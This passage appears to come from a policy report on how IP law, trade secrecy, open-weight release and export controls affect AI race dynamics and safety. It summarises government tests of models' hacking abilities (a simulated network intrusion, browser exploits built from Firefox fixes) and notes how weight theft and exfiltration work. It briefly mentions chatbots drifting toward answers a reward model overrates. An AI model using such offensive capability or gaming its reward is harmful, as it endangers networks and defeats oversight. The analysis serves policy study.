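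Bostrom argues that a leader with close rivals can't pause. Suppose a method for controlling an AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is ready. A company with a two-month lead would lose it by doing the work. It also couldn't accept a safety measure that made its AI a hundred times slower. Researchers might be able to do some of this work in advance or share it, but Bostrom is concerned with safeguards that depend on the details of the finished system.

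Finally, a larger group of close rivals is more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom doubts some people's view that having many developers is safer because their AI systems could keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and nothing guarantees that competing AIs would protect people.

Bostrom also gives an argument for openness. The more developers expect to benefit from advanced AI even if they lose the race, the less reason they have to put speed before safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if sharing cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.15 but also reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, the risk would fall from 40 to 25 percent. But a promise to share is hard to make believable. Sharing early work doesn't commit a developer to sharing anything valuable if it can stop later. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that OpenAI had built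 openness into its brand identity, but the company now keeps its leading models' weights private.

| What a developer shares | Main effect on the race | Bostrom's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and source code | Rivals catch up sooner | Good for now, risky near the end |
| Data | Removes another difference between rivals | No separate verdict |
| Safety techniques | Helps everyone be careful | Good, if little else leaks with them |
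| Capabilities and forecasts | Shows rivals how close they are, but helps society prepare | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Builds trust and may reduce enmity | Generally good |

IP law doesn't distinguish between safety research and capabilities research. A trade secret can cover a safety technique as easily as a way to train models faster, and the owner decides which to reveal.

Bostrom distinguishes a company's own choice to be open from a rule that forces everyone to be. A rule that discouraged secrecy and patents would make research less profitable, and so might slow AI development. Companies would still have some reasons to invest, because rivals need time to copy an idea and companies gain skills by doing research themselves. Slower development would be an advantage if the aim is to gain time for safety, although an economist interested in growth would usually consider it a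 drawback.

### Buying time or raising the stakes

People who favour strong protection argue that developers need a long lead to make time for safety testing, and that protection preserves the lead by slowing the spread of the leader's methods. A developer that is a year ahead can test its model for three months and stay in front, which it couldn't do if it were only a week ahead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that progresses partly by learning from the leader, which gives a rough idea of how much protection could help the leader. In one scenario, the leader is six months ahead, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. A leader that paused for six months would still have about 31 percent of its original lead at the end. If protection halved the rate at which advances spread and everything else stayed the same, the lead would eventually grow to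 12 months, and a follower would need 24 months to catch a leader that stopped. That would be much more than enough time for Bostrom's six months of control work.

Critics of strong protection reply that the slack is useless if the same rules make everyone more desperate to lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the rush to develop AI comes from competition for a prize. In its model, three laboratories each choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market but increases the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

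In this model a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by enough to outweigh what it loses. The required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3 percent a month, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. Laboratories acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because one of them wins the prize however slowly they all go.

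The three racing laboratories reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. If the prize made up a quarter of the final value instead of half, the racing laboratories would take about 29 months, with a 49 percent chance. On these numbers, making leadership less exclusive would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

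These figures rest on strong assumptions. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research. That choice builds much of the contest's importance into the model. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if you remove it first, but only 39 percent if you first make each laboratory count all the danger it creates. Competition for the prize matters either way, but we can't use the model to measure how much it matters in the real industry.

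Gan's conclusion about openness appears to contradict Bostrom's. Gan argues that if all three laboratories published every finding about capabilities immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race to tighten. Bostrom imagines developers who share nearly everything and then compete over the last step, so openness brings them closer together but leaves a prize to win. The disagreement is about whether openness could ever be complete. Gan accepts that companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings, so partial openness might well tighten the race, as Bostrom feared.

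Protection can also hide how far ahead the leader is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Call the rate at which safety advances g (with full-speed development equal to 1), the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits α, and the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them β. If the danger is constant once a firm has crossed the line, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

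(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs for the hazard rate are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to go slowly. Above 1, constant racing isn't stable. In between, both racing and restraint can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes competition between states for superintelligence in much the same way, as a trust dilemma in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it thinks the other will.

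In this model, fiercer competition for customers makes restraint easier to sustain, the opposite of what we might expect from Gan's model. If β rises to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because when both firms race, they cancel out more of each other's gains. But racing remains stable up to a hazard of 1, so the firms still need some reason to trust each other.

Secrecy makes that trust harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each firm develops a model internally for a while before its rival can see it. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other responds. With the discount rate of 3 and hazard of 0.6 used above, firms keep restraining themselves only if the delay is at most 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61. The units are arbitrary, but firms tolerate about seven times as much secrecy when the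 danger is greater.

Secrecy about capabilities is bad for an agreement to go slowly, because firms trying to keep the agreement need to see whether the others are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy can make an unrestrained race safer, since firms with no agreement may cut corners when they learn that the race is close. In principle, a developer could preserve its lead by keeping its training methods secret while still reporting what its internal models can do.

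### Have leaders used their leads?

The gaps between developers are hard to measure because outsiders can compare only released models, and a company may have a much stronger one in internal use. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One reason for keeping them internal was fear of distillation. Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders know particularly little about internally deployed systems, and that trade secrets sometimes justify the lack of disclosure.

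Leads also shrink in ways that trade-secret law does little to reverse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites open research, the leak of Meta's first Llama weights in March 2023 and frequent job moves. Distillation also shortens leads. If advances spread mainly through these channels, stronger trade-secret law would extend leads by much less than the halving in the earlier calculation.

GPT-4 is the best-known case of an AI developer using a lead for safety. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing the model. It had no close public competitor at the time, which fits the idea that a lead gives a company room to be careful. But the account is OpenAI's own, and "iteration" may include ordinary product work. Delaying the release also didn't necessarily slow research, since OpenAI could train its next model in the meantime.

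A lead in a race makes restraint possible, but past races show that it doesn't guarantee restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The missile race is perhaps a clearer case. In 1961 the United States learned that it had about 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Both cases involve governments in a military rivalry, however, and may be a poor guide to companies.

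Statements by AI executives in 2026 suggest that they don't feel able to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk then voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on the tools needed to pace development. Fudenberg and Koh say the usual obstacle is that each firm expects a rival to press ahead if it slows down itself.

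Executives have an interest in saying this because it excuses them from acting first and because, as critics have pointed out, an official slowdown could protect established companies from newcomers. Still, if the leading companies believed their legal protection gave them a comfortable lead, we would expect at least one to slow down without waiting for the others. Political pressure also discourages restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

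One company's restraint might not achieve much anyway, because its rivals may speed up in response. In Gan's model with three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than three times the value each company keeps whether or not it wins. With four companies, the prize must be more than eight times that value. Otherwise, rivals speed up. The size of the prize matters because one company's slowdown makes its rivals more likely to win, and a bigger prize then gives them more to lose from a catastrophe.

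Agreements that don't limit the speed of AI development have a similar weakness. On 29 September, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent reduced the risk from 75 to 54 percent, but the laboratories offset part of the gain by racing faster. An agreement among the companies to slow down might work better, but it could violate antitrust law.

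The evidence gives limited support to both views. Trade-secret law probably lengthens leads somewhat. Because it permits independent discovery, it doesn't raise the stakes as a strong patent would, which makes it less likely to backfire than the example in which the risk rose to 50 percent. But there is little evidence that leaders use the extra time to show restraint, and secrecy about internal models makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down together. Strong patents on essential training methods would be riskier, since they would raise the stakes and disclose the methods that give the leader its head start.

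### What the models leave out

These models of the race are too pessimistic because they include safety only as a cost to companies. In practice, customers may pay for a reliable system and courts may award damages for a harmful one, and both give companies a reason to be careful. Some training methods also make an AI system both safer and more useful, so a company in a hurry may adopt them anyway.

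Other omissions make the models too optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues let only the winner cause a disaster, but a losing company's AI can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions matter. When enmity is 0.9 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, teams choose less safety if both teams' precautions count equally. They choose 55 percent of the level they would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, as long as neither level reaches the maximum. This happens because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

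Researchers also tend to treat as fixed some things that companies can change. Gan holds the share of computing power spent on safety constant, and Fudenberg and Koh let safety knowledge advance at a set rate whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does the same and includes only two players, and it acknowledges both limits. If protection gives a leader more profit, the leader could spend some of it on safety research. The leader could also spend the profit on chips and extend its lead in the next round, a possibility that none of these models includes.

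National borders limit IP law more than they limit the spread of models. The threat of legal action may deter an American company from using stolen methods, but it is much weaker against a developer in a country that won't enforce an American judgment. Stronger American trade-secret law could therefore hold back domestic followers while leaving foreign ones almost unaffected. A leader whose closest rival was another American company might extend its lead by several months under such a law, but a leader worried mainly about a rival in China would gain very little.

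## Open-weight release, theft and the spread of dangerous capabilities

A trailing developer in any country can skip most of the work of catching up if it obtains a leading model's weights, either because the leading developer published them or because someone stole them. IP law treats release and theft very differently at first, but the legal position is almost the same once copies have spread.

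### Before and after the weights get out

Trade-secret law lets owners keep their information secret but doesn't require them to, so it can't stop a developer from publishing its own weights. Only someone else's rights could stop it. For example, a novelist might argue that the weights contain a copy of a novel, or a competitor might argue that the developer built the model with stolen secrets and ask a court to forbid their disclosure. Either would need a ruling before the weights are uploaded, from a court that the developer has to obey.

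The law can do more about theft. It provides for penalties and enforces confidentiality agreements, and in extraordinary cases the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a US court order officers to seize a computer without warning its owner, to stop a secret from spreading. Seizure works only if the developer notices the theft quickly and knows where the copy is, so it's of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

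Trade-secret protection ends once the weights are generally known, whether the owner or a thief put them online. In 2004 a California appeals court considered how far a secret can spread before it loses protection, in a case about a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. Programmers had posted the program in 1999, and the industry body that licensed the protection sued people who had republished it. The court threw out an order against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the program had already spread so widely that the protection method was probably no longer secret. It added that a brief or obscure posting wouldn't necessarily destroy a secret. A developer might therefore keep its rights if it gets a leaked file taken down within hours, but probably not if it takes a week.

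| | Developer publishes | Thief keeps the copy private | Thief puts the copy online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What IP law can do beforehand | Almost nothing, unless someone else's rights are at stake | Deter insiders and bind business partners | The same |
| What it can do afterwards | Let the developer enforce its licence against people who agreed to it | Punish the thief, stop companies from knowingly using the weights, and order the seizure of copies | Punish the thief and, for a short time, support takedown requests |
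| Can anyone recall the weights? | No | Perhaps, if a court can reach every copy | Only very early on |

Theft without a public leak gives the weights to fewer people than publication does, but those people are more likely to be both capable and hostile, and nobody else gets to study the model. A thief can also take closed models. The best of these are months ahead of the best published ones, so stealing one gives the thief abilities that no published model offers yet.

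### Security levels for weights

A developer has to take reasonable steps to protect its weights if it wants trade-secret rights in them, but a court may accept security measures that would not stop a spy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND described 38 ways of attacking weights and defined five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 their highest-priority operations, which might involve a thousand specialists and a billion dollars. RAND judged level 5 unachievable at the time.

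A court would probably accept something like level 3 as reasonable, so a developer could meet the legal standard and win its lawsuit even though it had lost the weights to a foreign government.

Some protections against theft depend on the size of the weights file. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A thief could copy that much data over a one-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours. If the developer capped outgoing data at one megabit a second, copying it would take 144 days, giving its staff much longer to notice. The cap is harder to apply to computers that serve customers, because they have to send out answers all day.

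### Why companies give weights away

Publishing weights usually makes commercial sense when a company earns its money from something else. Nvidia sells chips, so good free models increase demand for its product. Publication can also attract cloud customers and recruits, as free AI code did in the 2010s. It can undercut a rival that depends on selling access to its models, and encourage other companies to build tools around the developer's designs.

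Releasing weights can also be a defensive choice. Sacra's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights*, a piece of investor research, attributes Moonshot's release of an earlier model in July 2025 to competitive pressure. DeepSeek and other open developers had changed what customers expected to pay, and Chinese businesses wanted models they could run on their own computers.

These invented numbers illustrate how IP law might affect the decision to publish weights. A leading developer earns $100 million a year by keeping its model closed. If it published the weights, it would lose $80 million as customers moved to cheaper hosts, but gain $60 million from cloud sales and easier hiring. It would then earn $80 million, so it stays closed. A weaker developer earns $30 million from its closed model. If it published, it would also lose four-fifths of its earnings, or $24 million, and gain the same $60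 million. It would then earn $66 million, so it publishes.

Stronger trade-secret law would barely affect either company, since both can already keep their weights secret. If the law were weaker, the leader still wouldn't publish its weights, and would probably spend more on security and share them with fewer partners.

A right that survived publication, such as a clear copyright in weights, could change the leader's decision. If it let the leader recover half of its lost $80 million by charging hosts, publishing would bring in $120 million and the leader would publish. Stronger IP could therefore lead to more open release, and so to more proliferation. Copyright in training data, however, discourages open release, because publishing the weights exposes a developer to claims that they contain other people's books.

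Some developers reconsider how openly they release weights as their models become more valuable. Meta became the best-known American publisher of weights through its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an interface. Moonshot kept publishing weights but tightened its licence.

Open release may also affect how much companies invest in better models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment at the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, people worried about racing could count this effect in favour of open weights, since in Gan's model a smaller prize gives each laboratory less reason to hurry. But closed developers have kept spending enormous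 sums while free models followed close behind, so any such effect has probably been small.

### Three licences

Models that are all called open-weight can have quite different licences. The table compares Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, Meta's licence for Llama 4 and the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b.

| | Kimi K3 | Llama 4 | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
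| Permitted use | Any lawful use, but large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement | Most uses, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission, and a policy bans a list of harmful uses | Any lawful use |
| Training a competing model | Allowed | Allowed, but the name of a model released to others must begin with "Llama" | Allowed |
| Duties on altered versions | Keep the licence notice; very large products must display "Kimi K3" | Pass on the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Keep the notices and mark changed files |

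The licence that Moonshot AI published with K3's weights requires a company that sells access to models to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. Willison notes that the licence for the earlier K2 required only that very large products display the model's name.

None of the three licences bans using the model to train a competitor, though *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, reports that some open-weight licences do. Early Llama licences included such a ban. Moonshot therefore lets anyone use K3 to train a competing model, which is what American companies accuse Moonshot of doing with their models.

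On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Competition usually pushes prices down when anyone may host a model without paying its developer. The matching prices could mean that the new clause gives Moonshot some control over its hosts, but they could also just reflect the cost of running such a large model, and one day of prices is weak evidence for either explanation.

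A licence can do very little about misuse by someone who downloads a model anonymously. The only relevant term in the K3 licence requires users to obey the law, which they have to do anyway. Meta's list of banned uses is longer, but Meta can't see what people do with their own copies and often doesn't know who they are. Even if Meta did identify a criminal, it would be suing for breach of a licence after the harm was done.

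Licences have more influence over companies that can be identified and have money to lose. A developer could require every business that hosts its model to filter dangerous requests and close abusive accounts. Moonshot is well placed to insist on this because large hosts have to negotiate with it, but its published licence doesn't require either measure.

### How far open models trail

The most recent measurement, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (Z.ai), six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

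Epoch AI's latest estimate for general ability, from May, is that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, measured a larger gap at about the same time, finding that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the answers by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models.

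AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can watch for misuse and ban users, and defenders with access can use the models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Later, open models offer the same ability without those safeguards, often for less money. One attempt at a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, though repetition won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

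In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed an unusually large jump in hacking ability. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match it. If a closed model's weights were stolen, there could be no time to prepare.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes the model as having 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Outsiders had 11 days to test the model while Moonshot could still change its mind about publishing them.

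AISI and CAISI used the time to test K3's hacking skills, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In one test, the model tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

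Another test used 41 real flaws in software from the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would often be harder to attack.

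Meanwhile, American officials were objecting to K3 on IP grounds. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). A day later, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot published K3's weights anyway on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

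Before Moonshot released the model, the US government had evidence of dangerous abilities and an allegation of copying, but no practical way to prevent publication. A trade-secret case would have taken months or years, and a Chinese company could have ignored the judgment. Sanctions could still damage Moonshot's business, but they wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

The Chinese government could have stopped the release, and may stop later ones. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which many people took as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. At the moment, that decision probably matters more for proliferation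 than any likely change in American IP law.

### Export controls

An IP owner can give up its rights, so IP law can't stop a developer that wants to publish its model weights. Export controls can, at least in principle, because the government decides what may leave the country regardless of what the owner wants.

A month before K3's release, the United States used this power to restrict two closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after reviewing its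 national security concerns, and customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

That was a real recall, which nobody could attempt with K3, but it was very blunt. An order about foreigners also took the models away from Americans, including anyone using them to find and fix security flaws. The order's legal basis was debatable, since using a model on someone else's computer may not count as exporting it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

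In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of certain closed weights, but it exempted any model whose weights were public, as *The open-weight paradox* describes. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the whole rule. The exemption made some sense, because a licence requirement achieves nothing once anyone can download the weights. But it also meant that developers could avoid the control by publishing their weights, which cannot be undone.

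Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is an obvious candidate. Just holding K3's weights in memory takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people will rent access from a host instead of running it themselves. Governments can regulate hosts in their own countries, but determined users can find hosts elsewhere, and smaller models need much less hardware.

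Any American rule against publishing weights might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment safeguards either way. If the government had to justify each refusal to a court, it would find it harder to block a release as quickly as Commerce blocked Fable 5.

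### Should governments restrict open weights?

The main argument for restricting open-weight releases is that a mistaken release cannot be undone, and there is good evidence that open models can now do harmful things. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned those fixes into attacks that worked with a single click, for roughly $1,000 each. CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

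The harm that open weights add is much harder to estimate. These tests measure what a model can do, but they don't count the attacks that criminals couldn't have carried out with a closed model or older tools. The extra risk is probably greatest in the months after an open model gains a new ability, before defenders have caught up.

Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. Customers who depended on Fable 5 in June lacked that assurance. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions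 more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox result partly supports both views. Mozilla could run the same model to see which fixes reveal the most and send those out sooner, but it can't make people install them.

Banning open-weight releases in one country might achieve little. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. These are good arguments against a blanket American ban, but they are weaker against restricting only the most capable models,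 since few users need those and even a few months' delay gives defenders more time.

Companies' positions in this debate tend to match their business interests. Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter in July warning against broad restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

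There are options between a ban and no rules at all. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises treating models as simply open or closed. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty as other developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Current rules are often lighter for open models. The EU's AI Act exempts them from some documentation duties and, according to Cooley, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover them. Leaving open models out of the review is odd, because developers can't withdraw them after release as they can closed models.

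Kimi K3's release suggests a workable procedure in which a developer could offer a new model through its own service first, let government testers examine it, and publish the weights only if its abilities fell below an agreed limit. Moonshot took the first two steps, but its decision to publish didn't depend on the test results.

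## How safety research spreads between developers and outside researchers

A developer can share its safety methods while keeping its model weights private. It can describe a method in a paper, release the code, or let rivals and outside researchers test the result. IP law allows the developer to do any of these or to share nothing.

### How one method reached everyone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-known safety method to have spread from a research paper into rivals' products. It trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, which helps when people can recognise what they want but can't write it down as a formula. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version together in 2017. They taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking a person, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked more like a backflip.

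For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. An answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88 percent of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the chatbot's answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

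RLHF also made products much better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

| Step | What happened with RLHF | What could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Staff at two companies worked on it together | Confidentiality agreements |
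| Publication | The 2017 paper | Either employer's decision to keep a trade secret |
| Code and data | OpenAI released code for language models in 2019, and Anthropic released human comparisons in 2022 | Copyright in the code, secrecy for the data |
| Use by rivals | Anthropic, Google and Meta trained their own models with it | A patent |
| Testing on other models | Outsiders compare how often chatbots refuse harmful requests | Terms of use, and secrecy about the weights |

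People carried the method between companies too. Dario Amodei, one of the 2017 paper's authors, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

Developers share the later refinements much less freely. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used RLHF but gave no details of its training method, citing competition and safety. A rival can therefore learn the basic method from public papers but not how the leading companies choose their comparisons or catch a reward model's mistakes.

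Some safety researchers regret that RLHF spread so easily, because it helped turn language models into a profitable product and so intensified the race. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, argued in 2023 that RLHF's effect on the pace of AI was modest because simpler methods worked nearly as well. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making the eventual change more abrupt. No one can test these claims directly, but the case shows how hard it is to release safety research without also releasing something commercially useful.

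### Patents on safety methods

OpenAI and DeepMind could have patented RLHF after publishing it and restricted its use, since US law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent. Companies do patent safety technology. Preamble, a small American firm, obtained a US patent in 2024 on defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, such as a web page. But no company appears to have enforced a patent on an AI safety method in court. Suing a rival for making its model safer would look bad, and the rival might countersue. OpenAI has also pledged to use its patents only defensively, with a vague exception for anyone who engages in activities that harm the company or its users.

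Infringement is also hard to detect when the patent covers a training method. It may be easier to detect when the patent covers a filter that checks each prompt, because an outsider can send prompts and study which ones the filter blocks. If patents ever obstruct safety work, I expect them to affect defences of this kind first.

### Reasons to share and reasons to withhold

Publishing safety work improves a company's reputation and helps it recruit researchers, who often want credit for their discoveries. It can also prevent accidents elsewhere that would lead to new regulation of the whole industry or public anger at it.

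A paper on a safety method may reveal how the developer trains its models, or help a rival improve its product. It may also expose faults that customers, journalists and opposing lawyers can use. Secrecy is sometimes the safer choice, since a detailed account of how a filter works can help attackers get around it.

Suppose five developers each have a 4 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and any accident costs every developer $2 billion. One of them finds a method that halves the chance. If it shares the method with the other four, the expected number of accidents falls by 0.08, which saves each developer $160 million. If sharing would also cost the inventor $300 million in sales, because the method makes rivals' products better, it will keep the method to itself. But the other four would together gain $640 million from fewer accidents alone.

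With these invented numbers, the other four could pay the inventor for a licence and everyone would be better off. In practice, that deal is harder to make because the inventor can't easily prove that a secret method works without revealing it, each rival would rather let the others pay, and an agreement among leading competitors may draw antitrust scrutiny.

### A constitution anyone can copy

Anthropic gave away part of its safety work in January 2026, when it published the constitution it uses to train Claude, a long document about how the model should behave and why. It released the text under CC0 1.0, a public-domain dedication written by the non-profit Creative Commons. Under CC0, the owner gives up copyright and related rights, including database rights, as far as the law allows, and grants an unconditional licence where it doesn't. Anyone can copy the constitution, rewrite it, train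 a model on it or sell it without asking or crediting Anthropic. CC0 expressly excludes patents and trademarks.

The dedication removes a fairly small obstacle, because copyright never covered the ideas in the document and a rival could already have written its own version. The rival lacks the code, data and experience needed to turn a document into a model's behaviour. The release resembles a suggestion in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) that developers reveal what they train a system to aim for but not how they train it.

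Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data. A rival is free to try the same method with its own model, but Anthropic bans using Claude's outputs to build competing models.

### What developers publish

Between January 2022 and July 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers on making advanced AI safe. Using a broader definition, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and a group of leading American universities. The companies concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing. Their records of how people use their models give them the best information about what goes wrong after release, so outsiders can't easily fill the gap in research on those problems.

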